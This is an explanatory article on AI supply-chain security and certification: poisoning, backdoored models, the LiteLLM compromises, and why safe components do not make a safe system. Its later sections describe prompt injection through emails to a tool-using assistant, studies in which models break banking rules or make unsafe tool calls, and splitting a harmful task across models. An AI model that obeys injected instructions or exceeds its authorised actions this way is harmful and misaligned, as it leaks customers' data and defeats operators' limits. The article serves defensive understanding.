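# Supply chains and relations between companies in the cybersecurity certification of AI systems

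## What a cybersecurity certificate covers and what an AI system is made of

In cybersecurity certification, an independent body examines a product, service or organisation and formally states that it met certain security requirements at that time. Operating systems, passport chips and payment terminals commonly carry such certificates, and buyers rely on them because few can examine a product themselves. AI systems are harder to certify because a certificate usually covers one product or one organisation, while an AI provider assembles its system from models, data, software, hardware and hosted services, most of which other companies made. How far certification should trace those parts back to their makers is disputed, since each step back takes time and money and involves trade secrets.

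### How certification works

Certification is one form of conformity assessment, which covers every way of demonstrating that a thing meets requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual sequence. Somebody sets the requirements, normally in a standard. An assessor (the laboratory, auditor or certification body that examines the evidence) then tests, inspects or audits. A reviewer decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and if it is, the certification body issues the certificate. Many schemes add surveillance, repeating some of the checks later to see whether the certificate still holds.

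The choice of requirements limits what testing and certification can cover. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers only the electrical safety of the cord, the laboratory does not examine the heating element, however well it tests the cord.

Somebody must also define the scope, meaning the exact parts, versions and settings that the certificate covers. This scope can be narrow. In February 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP7, an operating system for servers, under the Common Criteria, the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The certification report (BSI, 2026) specifies the version, the installation guide customers must follow and four hardware platforms. The requirements came from a US government-approved profile for operating systems, with two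 supplements on encrypted connections. An independent laboratory, atsec, ran about 100 tests, most of them through the system's external interfaces.

That scope includes code that SUSE did not originate, such as the Linux kernel and version 3.1.4 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A certificate can therefore cover third-party components, meaning those the system's provider did not make. The scope excludes the graphical administration tools, the applications a customer installs, and the hardware with its firmware. The hardware is assumed to be trustworthy without being assessed. According to the report, the operating system "relies on being installed on trusted hardware", and the customer has to decide whether a given machine can be trusted. According to BSI's *Certification of products*, the process also assumes that the developer's own staff are trustworthy, which the agency cannot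 verify.

BSI issued the SUSE certificate without endorsement or warranty. It is valid until 23 February 2031, but BSI can revoke it earlier, especially if an exploitable vulnerability is found, and SUSE must immediately report any vulnerability it learns of. BSI also recommends regular re-assessment, for example every year, when someone else builds the certified product into a larger system or relies on the result in another certification. Attack methods improve over time, so a five-year-old test result is weak evidence that a product can resist current attacks.

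The European Union has its own scheme, EUCC, based on the same standard. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), the certificate or its report must make clear whether it covers the whole product or only parts of it. The applicant commits to advertising the product as certified only within that scope, and to selling only products "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. A certificate is normally valid for at most five years.

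It is hard to keep software identical to the version that was certified. According to the CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a certificate for version 1.0 does not apply to version 1.0.1. The new version can be brought back under a certificate, and an amendment to the EU scheme, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), sets out how, depending on the size of the change. A minor change does not weaken the assurance behind the certificate, and the certification body can handle it through a maintenance procedure. A major change may weaken that assurance and requires re-evaluation. The amendment lists a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, so a supplier that fixes one promptly may, for a while, sell a safer product without a valid certificate. Even an unchanged product can need re-assessment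 when the threats to it change. If it fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

### Kinds of certificate

In a self-declaration of conformity, the supplier itself states that its product meets the requirements. The supplier may have good evidence, including reports from an outside laboratory, but no independent body has decided whether that evidence is sufficient. Carnahan and Phelps consider self-declaration suitable where failure would do little harm, or where the law punishes false claims and allows bad products to be removed from the market. The EUCC does not allow self-declaration.

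Independent assessors also work in different ways. An auditor checks records and statements to see whether a company meets the requirements, while a laboratory evaluates the product itself. The difference matters for AI. An audit can establish that a company has a rule for checking the models it downloads and that its staff follow it, but not whether a particular model contains something harmful. Somebody has to examine the model to find that out, using a method that can detect the harm.

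Certificates also differ in what they cover. The SUSE certificate is a product certificate, tied to a version. A service certificate covers something a provider operates for its customers, such as a hosting platform. Customers use the service without receiving a copy of it, and the provider can change it overnight, so the assessor has to examine how the provider runs it. An organisation certificate covers how a company manages some part of its business. The best-known one in security follows ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A certification body compares the company's policies and procedures with the standard, within a stated scope, and returns for further audits. A company can hold such a certificate and still ship an insecure product, because the assessor does not evaluate the product.

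A separate body examines assessors' competence and impartiality in a process called accreditation. Accreditation gives some reason to trust an assessor's work, but it does not widen the scope of a certificate.

### The parts of an AI system

The AI model is one component among many in the systems that Smith and Ingram examined at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States (*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, 2025). The supply chain around it has six parts, and an attacker can enter through any of them: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

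**Training data** are the examples from which a model learns. Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to change what the model learns. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) describes a simple way to poison very large datasets. The publisher of such a dataset often distributes only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the current contents. If one of the listed domains has expired, an attacker can register it and choose what later users download from it as training data.

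**Models** are files of numbers, called parameters, that are set by training and determine how the system responds. Many developers avoid the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can obtain and run. They get these from model hubs such as Hugging Face, public sites for sharing models and datasets. Smith and Ingram recount that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. The files exploited a storage format that lets hidden code run as soon as a user loads the model, and similar ones were still being found a year later.

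A scan for malicious code would miss tampering that changes only the model's parameters. Such tampering can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. In one laboratory demonstration, an image model recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but reported a speed limit when a sign had a small yellow square on it.

**Software** includes the frameworks for training and running models and the many libraries they use. A dependency is a component that another component needs in order to work, and an indirect dependency is a dependency of a dependency. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to the main public index for the Python programming language. They gave it the same name as torchtriton, a genuine dependency of PyTorch, which is a leading AI framework. Because the installation tool gave priority to the public index, people installing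 a test version of PyTorch received the malicious package, which copied user names, system files and other data from their machines. Many of them had probably never heard of torchtriton.

**Infrastructure** means the systems on which developers build, store and run everything else. Smith and Ingram describe configuration errors in the automated build system of TensorFlow, another AI framework. These errors would have let an outsider take over the build machines and publish malicious releases under the project's name.

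**Hardware** for AI consists largely of specialised processors, which need their own drivers and firmware. A flaw in this low-level code can undermine the software that runs on top of it. The SUSE evaluation relied on the drivers and firmware without checking them.

**Third-party services** are functions that another company runs on its own computers, from data storage to a complete AI model that customers use over the internet. They often handle confidential material. Smith and Ingram cite a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, where attackers could extract data through the documents that guided its answers.

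Some of these examples carry more weight than others. The files on Hugging Face and the fake torchtriton package were real malware in public circulation. The TensorFlow and Copilot cases were weaknesses that an attacker could have used, and the stop sign was an experiment.

### A customer-service assistant and the companies behind it

For example, a software firm might build an assistant that answers questions from a furniture retailer's customers about deliveries and returns. The software firm is the integrator, the company that builds the system from components. The companies that make those components are the suppliers, and the retailer, which uses the system, is the deployer.

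The firm wrote the instructions that steer the assistant, the code that connects it to the retailer's order records, and the chat window. It pays a large AI company for access to the language model that generates the answers. It also downloaded a small open-weight model to sort incoming questions by subject, and it sends messages in foreign languages to an outside translation service. All of this runs on rented cloud servers.

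| Part | Who made it | What the integrator can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The AI company, the maker of the sorting model, and the authors of countless web pages | Whatever the two model makers publish about it |
| Models | The AI company; the maker of the sorting model | The language model's answers; the sorting model's full file, although its parameters do not read like code |
| Software | The integrator itself and many open-source projects | The source code, in principle, including that of indirect dependencies |
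| Infrastructure | The cloud company | Its own settings and the cloud company's reports |
| Hardware | Chip and server makers | Almost nothing directly |
| Third-party services | The translation company | The translations, the contract and any certificates |

The roles overlap more than the table shows. The retailer is the deployer, but it also supplies the order records, and errors in those records become errors in the assistant's answers. Sheh and Geappen, who discuss the similar case of a hospital buying a chatbot for its doctors, allow one company to hold several roles and several companies to share one. The hospital negotiates with an integrator, but it depends just as much on the companies that develop and host the software and on those that create the models.

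Little information comes back along that chain. Sheh and Geappen write that most makers of large general-purpose models take a black-box "trust us" approach and allow little or no tracing of their own suppliers. They advise the hospital to learn at least who made the model and which version it is, so that somebody can watch for announcements of problems. Even this can be difficult. They describe a chatbot that normally uses a specialised medical model but switches silently to a general one whenever the medical model is unavailable. A hospital that had carefully vetted the medical model would get no sign that its doctors were reading answers from a different one. Sheh and Geappen suggest that the hospital forbid the silent switch and have the chatbot show which model is running.

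### Records that can travel with a component

An AI bill of materials, one of several kinds of record meant to make the supply chain easier to see, is a machine-readable list of the models, data, software and services in an AI system, with their versions and origins. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a voluntary minimum set of contents for such lists and compared them to a list of ingredients. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a short notice from the French agency, gives faster response to newly found vulnerabilities as the practical reason for keeping one. However, the list helps only with components that somebody already knows to be bad, because a backdoored model would appear on it under its ordinary name and version.

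A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. SUSE signs the packages of its operating system so that a customer's machine can reject an altered copy. A valid signature does not prove anything about the file's quality, since a publisher can also sign a poisoned dataset. A provenance record is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a file. It could help a user distinguish the genuine torchtriton from a package of the same name built elsewhere, but its reliability depends on the honesty and security of whoever ran the build.

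Suppose the software firm seeks a certificate for its assistant. If the scheme followed the pattern of the SUSE certificate, the firm could limit the scope to its own code and list the language model, the cloud and the chips as surroundings that the retailer has to trust. Even if the assessor did faultless work and the certificate was accurate, those parts would not have been assessed. The firm could also include the sorting model in the scope, as SUSE did with OpenSSL, but the assessor would then need a way to test it, and perhaps answers from a company that had not applied for certification. In either case, the retailer sees one company's name on the certificate, and that name does not show which of the other companies' parts were assessed.

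## Incidents in which AI components were compromised

The firm that built the furniture retailer's assistant pays one company for a language model. If it wanted to switch between several companies' models, it might add LiteLLM, an open-source gateway library that connects software to more than 100 models through a single interface. A gateway usually holds a business's access keys to all the models it calls, which makes it attractive to thieves. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, in March and in October. The company behind it was advertising security certificates before the first attack and had a new audit report before the second. It published detailed accounts of both attacks.

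### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attackers got in through Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run it in their build pipelines, the automated steps that test, package and publish a program. On 19 March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP used an automated account belonging to the Trivy project to publish a malicious version. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub, the main site for hosting source code. A project that requested an older version by its label could therefore receive the malicious one too. SOCRadar, a security company, traces the whole chain of attacks to one credential that its owner had replaced but not fully revoked.

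LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy without specifying a version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe two further weaknesses: all pipeline steps shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing releases were permanently stored in it. As they understand it, the malicious scanner read those credentials while it ran. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public Python index that had also carried the fake torchtriton. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and did not need to change its source code, in which the company later found nothing malicious.

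Both versions collected passwords and access keys from the machines that ran them and sent these to the attackers. In 1.82.8 the malware started whenever Python did, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how a mistake in the malware made it keep starting new copies of itself until the machine of one user, McMahon, ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings, which spread within the hour.

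LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the packages were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI quarantined them, but it advises anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM from PyPI before 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* uses the same longer window. Some people received the malware without choosing to install LiteLLM, because other software they used, such as a framework for building AI agents, depended on it. Customers running LiteLLM's official container image (a package of the gateway and everything it needs) were safe, because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

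Estimates of the damage are much less precise than the timeline. In August the security company CloudSEK published a reconstruction based on stolen data that the attackers had left in public view. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* that the data covered more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines. SOCRadar applies the second figure to pipeline files instead, and one pipeline can produce many files. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes only that the releases "may have exposed" credentials. An organisation in the data did not necessarily suffer a further break-in. The estimate took five months to appear, and it relied on data the attackers left behind because the victims could not work out their own exposure.

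### The certificates and the dispute over Delve

In spring 2025, LiteLLM's documentation listed an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type I report, with a Type II report due that April. SOC 2 is a US framework under which an independent auditor reports on a service company's controls, such as who may change its systems and how it handles incidents. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers how they worked over a period, often several months. The company was still advertising SOC 2 and ISO 27001 at the time of the March attack.

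Neither covers the library itself, and version 1.82.7 did not exist until the attackers uploaded it. However, an audit of access controls could question weaknesses in the pipeline, such as permanently stored publishing credentials. Whether an auditor should have objected depends on whether the scope included the pipeline and how closely the auditor looked. The Trivy project was less likely to be covered, because a SOC 2 report can leave out suppliers' controls.

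LiteLLM had done its compliance work through Delve, a start-up that sells software for automating such work. Critics accused Delve of falsely assuring its customers that they met the standards, which Delve denied. LiteLLM's account of the attack does not link Delve to it. The dispute matters because a buyer who relies on a certificate also relies on the companies that gathered and examined the evidence for it, usually without knowing who they are. If the accusation were true, the certificates would be weak evidence about LiteLLM's controls, and in either case they would not have covered the malicious packages.

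Six days after the attack, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 again, this time with Vanta, another compliance company. The company was also looking for independent auditors to check the result.

### Repairs after March

LiteLLM also rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff describe a plan to separate testing, security scanning and publishing, so that a compromised scanner could no longer reach the publishing credentials. Short-lived credentials would replace the stored ones. The company would specify exact versions of the tools in its pipeline and wait before adopting new versions, so that others had time to discover a malicious release. It hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to investigate the attack, and the security firm Veria Labs to examine the software.

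The company then checked its earlier releases by comparing each published package with the source code it was supposed to come from. This helps detect attacks like the one in March, in which the malicious code existed only in the published packages. LiteLLM listed 20 PyPI releases as clean, up to and including 1.82.6, and Veria Labs independently reviewed the finding. LiteLLM advised affected users to go back to 1.82.6 or an earlier safe version until a new release was ready.

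That advice was sound for avoiding tampering. A month later, however, LiteLLM disclosed a vulnerability in how its gateway checked access keys, which affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. These included the "clean" version 1.82.6 and 1.83.0, the first release from the rebuilt pipeline. A customer who stayed on an old version to avoid malicious updates would have kept an ordinary flaw that LiteLLM had since fixed. A product certificate tied to one version gives customers a similar reason not to update.

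LiteLLM also began to sign its container images. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to verify that a release came from the company even if somebody had stolen its publishing credentials, altered a file after publication or moved a version label. These signatures would not have protected the people affected in March, who had installed packages from PyPI.

### The October attack

The second attack began with a configuration file that LiteLLM published by mistake on 27 May 2026. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform, on which AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that staff quickly spotted the error, removed the file and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but did not revoke the master key.

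On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform. The agents there were working with an access token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Nobody had limited the token to the agents' task, so whoever held it controlled every repository the company had. That evening the attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens and deleted the traces within minutes. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

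Eleven days later, the attacker turned to the release process. LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them, and the attacker had tokens for two engineers.

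Jensen and Wang doubt that the old rule would have stopped the attack. With the owner's token, the attacker could have relaxed or removed it, just as they disabled the protections on the release repository after failing to get a change approved. The attacker probably used two engineers' identities to attract less attention. The stricter rule might still have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change, but the failures to revoke the key and limit the token were more serious.

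*Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives a detailed timeline, and Jensen and Wang add when the company found out.

| 21 October, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and points the pipeline to a lookalike source repository |
| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The container images follow |
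| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious releases |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images |

The package was available for about an hour and three quarters, and the images for about two and a half hours. The images took longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the registry.

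Some customers who had been safe in March were now exposed because the official container image was also malicious. The attacker's release had replaced the images under general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", which a customer's systems may follow automatically. Customers who stayed on a specific earlier version avoided the malicious release, as did those with LiteLLM's private enterprise release.

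*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the cloud security company Wiz that the malicious package was downloaded about 49,000 times. The number of affected organisations could be far lower, since an automated build system may download the same package repeatedly. There is better evidence that the theft worked, because within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Wiz compares this with a known type of fraud, in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

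Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. The October attacker remains unidentified.

### A signed release and a new audit report

In its follow-up of 30 October, LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. The plan made in March covered attackers who published from outside the pipeline or altered a release afterwards. In October the attacker controlled the pipeline, so the malicious release carried a genuine signature, and customers who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. A provenance record might have revealed the unfamiliar source, but only to somebody who noticed that "Berri-AI/litellm" was not the genuine "BerriAI/litellm".

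LiteLLM had also renewed its SOC 2 report by 8 September, six weeks before the malicious release, when its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced that an independent auditor had validated the result. The announcement presents this as the completion of the recertification promised in March, but does not mention ISO 27001, which was also part of the promise. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* lists only the SOC 2 Type II report when answering whether anyone has audited or certified the company.

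The leaked master key still worked on the day of the announcement. This does not prove that the auditor did poor work. Auditors commonly test a sample of cases, so an auditor could correctly find that a company has a procedure for revoking keys and generally follows it, and still miss the key that staff forgot. The experimental agent platform may also have been outside the audit's scope. A buyer reading the report could reasonably have expected that a key known to be public would not stay valid for months, but a SOC 2 report is not a guarantee that every control will always work.

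LiteLLM relaxed the approval rule in October, after the report came out, so no audit of an earlier period could have detected the change. A certification scheme could catch such a change only by monitoring these settings continuously or by requiring the company to report it beforehand. Either would burden a company trying to publish fixes quickly.

The follow-up post, *What we are changing after October 21*, aims to explain why the work done after March did not prevent the second attack. LiteLLM had already replaced its signing key on 23 October. In mid-November it replaced the stored key with "keyless" signing, which ties each signature to a verified identity through a short-lived certificate. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but it would not by itself stop an attacker who could again control the genuine pipeline.

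LiteLLM also announced a change to its release schedule on 2 November, along with a trial of a version with long-term support. Such a version could suit customers who want security fixes without frequent new features, and it would give an assessor a more stable product to examine.

Trail of Bits, a security company, examined LiteLLM's code under a programme it runs with OpenAI, and LiteLLM reported on 23 November that the work had finished. Fixes were to follow over three to four weeks. For the most severe vulnerabilities, customers of a new private registry receive the fix before LiteLLM publishes it, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit the flaw. This makes sense for customers with access, but a company that uses the public version in its own product has to wait for the fix, as do its customers.

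### A client library, a model hub and model files

On 11 May 2026 researchers at Aikido Security discovered a campaign that had put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript software, and of two packages on PyPI. The malicious PyPI releases included version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the library that developers use to connect Python programs to the models of the French company Mistral AI. The malware ran when a program loaded the library, and users had to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen. Even a thorough evaluation of Mistral's models would not have found the malware, because it was in the connecting library.

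LiteLLM offers access to Mistral's models but was not affected, because its gateway calls Mistral's service directly and never loads the mistralai library. Two integrators can therefore use the same model and face different risks, depending on how they connect to it. Once researchers had named the compromised version of the library, a company with accurate AI bills of materials could have searched them for that version instead of asking each development team.

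The model hub Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026. Hubs matter to certification because many integrators take components from them. An attacker who could replace files on a hub could give users something other than what the publisher uploaded, even if the publisher had done everything right. Users could detect the replacement by checking the publisher's signature, provided that the publisher had signed the original with a key kept outside the hub.

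Models can also be malicious when they are first uploaded. In November 2026, researchers reported five malicious model files after a scan of 3.27 million repositories, or about one file for every 650,000 repositories. The scan may have missed others, because a scanner finds only the kinds of harm it was built to detect. It is also unclear whether malicious models have become rarer since the discoveries of early 2024, because the two searches may have covered different kinds of harm.

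### How common compromise is, and whether certificates help

A count of malicious files is a poor measure of risk because a file does harm only if someone downloads it, and some components have far more users than others. One compromised release of LiteLLM was downloaded tens of thousands of times in under two hours. Estimating how often integrators receive a compromised component would require knowing how many components they install, how widely each is used and how many compromises go unnoticed.

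The last of these is the hardest to find out. McMahon discovered the March malware because it crashed his machine, and a better-written version might have gone unnoticed for longer. Backdoors in a model's parameters would leave even fewer traces, since they don't have to steal anything or contact an outside server. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent attacks that were easy to notice or that hit software popular enough for security companies to watch.

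The most detailed accounts come from the companies that were attacked, which have the logs but also have customers to reassure. LiteLLM deserves some credit for leaving its early statements about October online and warning that parts of them had turned out to be wrong. Outside researchers can confirm what was published and when, but an account of what happened inside the company depends largely on its own records, some of which the attacker had deleted.

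Two attacks on one company, LiteLLM, are not enough to show that certificates are useless or that it needed stricter ones. A fair comparison would need the number of certified and uncertified suppliers of similar components, and the number of compromises in each group over the same period. Even then, certified companies could suffer more attacks without being less secure, because popular suppliers attract more attackers and also have more customers who ask for certificates. Certified companies might also be better at detecting and disclosing attacks. Conversely, companies that seek certification may already take more care than others, so if they suffered fewer compromises, the certificate might not be the reason.

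## Why secure parts do not guarantee a secure system

Recorded incidents provide too little evidence to settle how far certification should extend, so much of the case for looking beyond a single product is theoretical. It draws on theories about how components interact, how small risks add up, what inspections can miss, and what assessors gain or lose by being strict.

### Assumptions about the surroundings

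A component is secure only under certain assumptions about its surroundings. Datta, Franklin and colleagues illustrate this with two programs in *On Adversary Models and Compositional Security*. Program A sends a message to program B, and B sends back an acknowledgement, which lets A conclude that B received the message. If a third program that can forge a sender's name is added, it can send A an acknowledgement in B's name when B has received nothing. A and B work exactly as before, but A's conclusion is no longer safe, because it depended on nobody being able to forge a name.

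The same thing happened to a real security standard. Many computers contain a tamper-resistant chip that keeps a record of the software loaded since the machine started. Before one program starts another, it adds the new program's fingerprint to the record, and the chip signs the record so that a remote party can check what is running. This works only if unrecorded software cannot write to the record. The original standard met that condition, but a later extension added an instruction that starts an unrecorded program with full access to the chip. Such a program could add fingerprints of approved software that it had never loaded, and the remote party would receive a properly signed but false record.

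An assessor who had approved the recording method under the original standard would have been correct, but the approval would no longer have been reliable once someone else extended the hardware. Datta and colleagues describe an analysis that found the conflict easily by listing the method's assumptions and checking the new instruction against them.

### A safe chatbot with tools and private data

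Suppose an assessor has tested the language model behind the furniture retailer's assistant as a chatbot and found that it refuses harmful requests. The software firm then lets the assistant look up orders, read customers' emails and send replies. The assistant now has access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out, which *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes as a dangerous combination.

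An attacker can email the retailer a message containing instructions for the assistant, such as to collect other customers' addresses and send them to an outside account. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from instructions in a text they are processing, so the assistant may comply. If it does, the order database answers a query from an authorised program, and the mail service delivers a message as it should. The model follows instructions, which is what makes it useful. An assessor could examine the database, the mail service and the model separately and find no fault in any of them.

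Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found weaknesses of this kind. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. A supplier can do that in its own product but cannot protect an integrator that combines its tools with other companies' tools.

The integrator can restrict the mail tool to the address on the order under discussion, or restrict the database to the orders of a customer who has logged in. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue for limits of this sort, outside the model. Whether sending an address is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, and the text the model receives does not contain that information. They even conclude that training cannot make an agent's actions safe. Training may still reduce the number of bad attempts, but nobody has established that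 an integrator can rely on it alone.

A chat test can also mislead when no attacker is hiding instructions in an email. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave each of five open-weight models 384 harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools for tasks such as making a wire transfer or retrieving a patient's record. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by skipping a required approval. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The lowest figure was for Command R 7B, which seldom used its tools, but every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe.

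Adding safety reminders to the models' standing instructions lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers also reworded the requests to mention specific tools, so access to the tools may not explain the whole gap.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared models with and without a transfer tool, using the same wording for both. The simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums. As a chatbot, Llama 3.1 70B never recommended breaking the rules. With the tool, it broke them or tried to in 63% of ordinary cases and in 85% of cases that described the transfer ambiguously, for instance as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B with the tool kept to the rules in ordinary cases but not in 76% of the ambiguous ones. Its text-only answers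 also violated the rules in up to 18% of cases in some categories, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant.

All these models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, whose rates could be quite different. An assessor would still have to measure those rates with the tools switched on.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes the simplest case of the problem, in which two agents each have one of the two abilities needed for a forbidden result. Each agent passes a test on its own, but together they can reach that result. Spera concedes that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades, and offers a method for computing which abilities a system can safely acquire, on which Spera's company has a provisional patent. Of 900 recorded sequences of tool use, 42.6% contained a step that needed several things at once.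 Most of these steps may be harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

Some combinations of models fall outside any certificate. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a person can split a harmful task between two models. A strong model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult parts that look innocent, and a weaker model with fewer safeguards does the easy parts that look harmful. No integrator has combined these models, so an assessor has no system to examine.

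### When guarantees do combine

Some guarantees still hold when programs are combined. In the example of the two programs, "B never acknowledges a message it has not received" stays true whatever else is running, because it concerns only B's own actions. Datta and colleagues build larger proofs from such statements by proving what each trusted program does, checking that every permitted interface preserves the necessary assumptions, and combining the results. The combined proof holds even alongside malicious programs, provided that they can act only through the checked interfaces.

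In cryptography, *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2013) defines security so strictly that a protocol meeting the definition stays secure in any context. Secure parts can therefore sometimes guarantee a secure whole. However, the definition requires an exact specification of what the protocol should do, and nobody has one for a language model that answers questions about products.

Certifiers of conventional systems have been cautious about building up assurance from separate components. Rushby and DeLong, in *Compositional Security Evaluation*, knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed this approach. To deal with interactions, certifiers examined the whole system and the inside of every component. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance for MILS* reports that the US aviation regulator certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and that certifiers kept the right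 to look inside an already evaluated component. Composite certification departs partly from this practice by reusing the evaluation of a certified component.

The work of inspecting everything grows very quickly. According to *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), software engineers have long dealt with faults that appear only in particular combinations of settings. Twenty on-off settings allow more than a million combinations.

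Assessors can avoid evaluating every part again by checking that each component's guarantees meet the assumptions other components rely on. *Component Security Integration*, by Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, describes a scheme in which each component enforces its own policy, and the policy of one component serves as an assumption for another. For the retailer's assistant, the supplier of the mail tool could guarantee that the tool writes only to the address on the order. That guarantee is precise, and a laboratory can test it. The model's certificate would list such a limit as an assumption, and the assessor of the finished assistant would check that the limit is in place. This takes much less work, but it depends on suppliers stating their assumptions fully.

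### How small risks add up

A system with many components has many ways to fail, even if the components don't interact. Suppose it has 200, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of compromising each one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 get through the year uncompromised is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 18%. Over five years, the normal maximum life of a certificate under the EU scheme, that chance rises to 63%.

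Suppose the integrator wrote ten of the 200 components, and certification made those ten perfectly safe. The yearly risk would fall only from 18.1% to 17.3%. To bring it below 1% by improving the components, the integrator would have to make each of the 200 about twenty times safer.

The 0.1% is only an illustration, because nobody has good figures for the real risk. A few components probably account for most of the risk, and the integrator may have given a compromised component too little access to do serious harm. The arithmetic is as much a reason to use fewer components as to certify more of them. Removing half of the 200 would cut the yearly risk to about 9.5%, the same as halving the risk of each.

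Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the compromises are independent, but components that share a dependency can fail together. In the extreme case, attackers can reach the 200 components only through one build tool, which they have a 0.1% chance of compromising. The chance that any component is compromised then drops from 18% to 0.1%, but a compromise affects all 200 at once. The average number of compromised components per year is 0.2 in both cases. A single integrator that assumes independence will therefore overestimate how often something goes wrong and underestimate how bad it can be. A regulator or insurer has more reason to worry, because the same tool may serve thousands of companies, as Trivy did.

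Shared dependencies are especially harmful where two safeguards are supposed to back each other up. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If both rely on the same open-weight model, one flaw in it could defeat them together, and the chance that both fail could be as high as 0.1%, a thousand times greater. An assessor who examined the safeguards separately could miss the shared model. Comparing their AI bills of materials might reveal it, if these include indirect dependencies.

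### What inspection can miss

Adding a component to the certification scope helps only if the assessor can find what is wrong with it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a malicious change that would go unnoticed even if someone read all the source code. Thompson's example was a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run.

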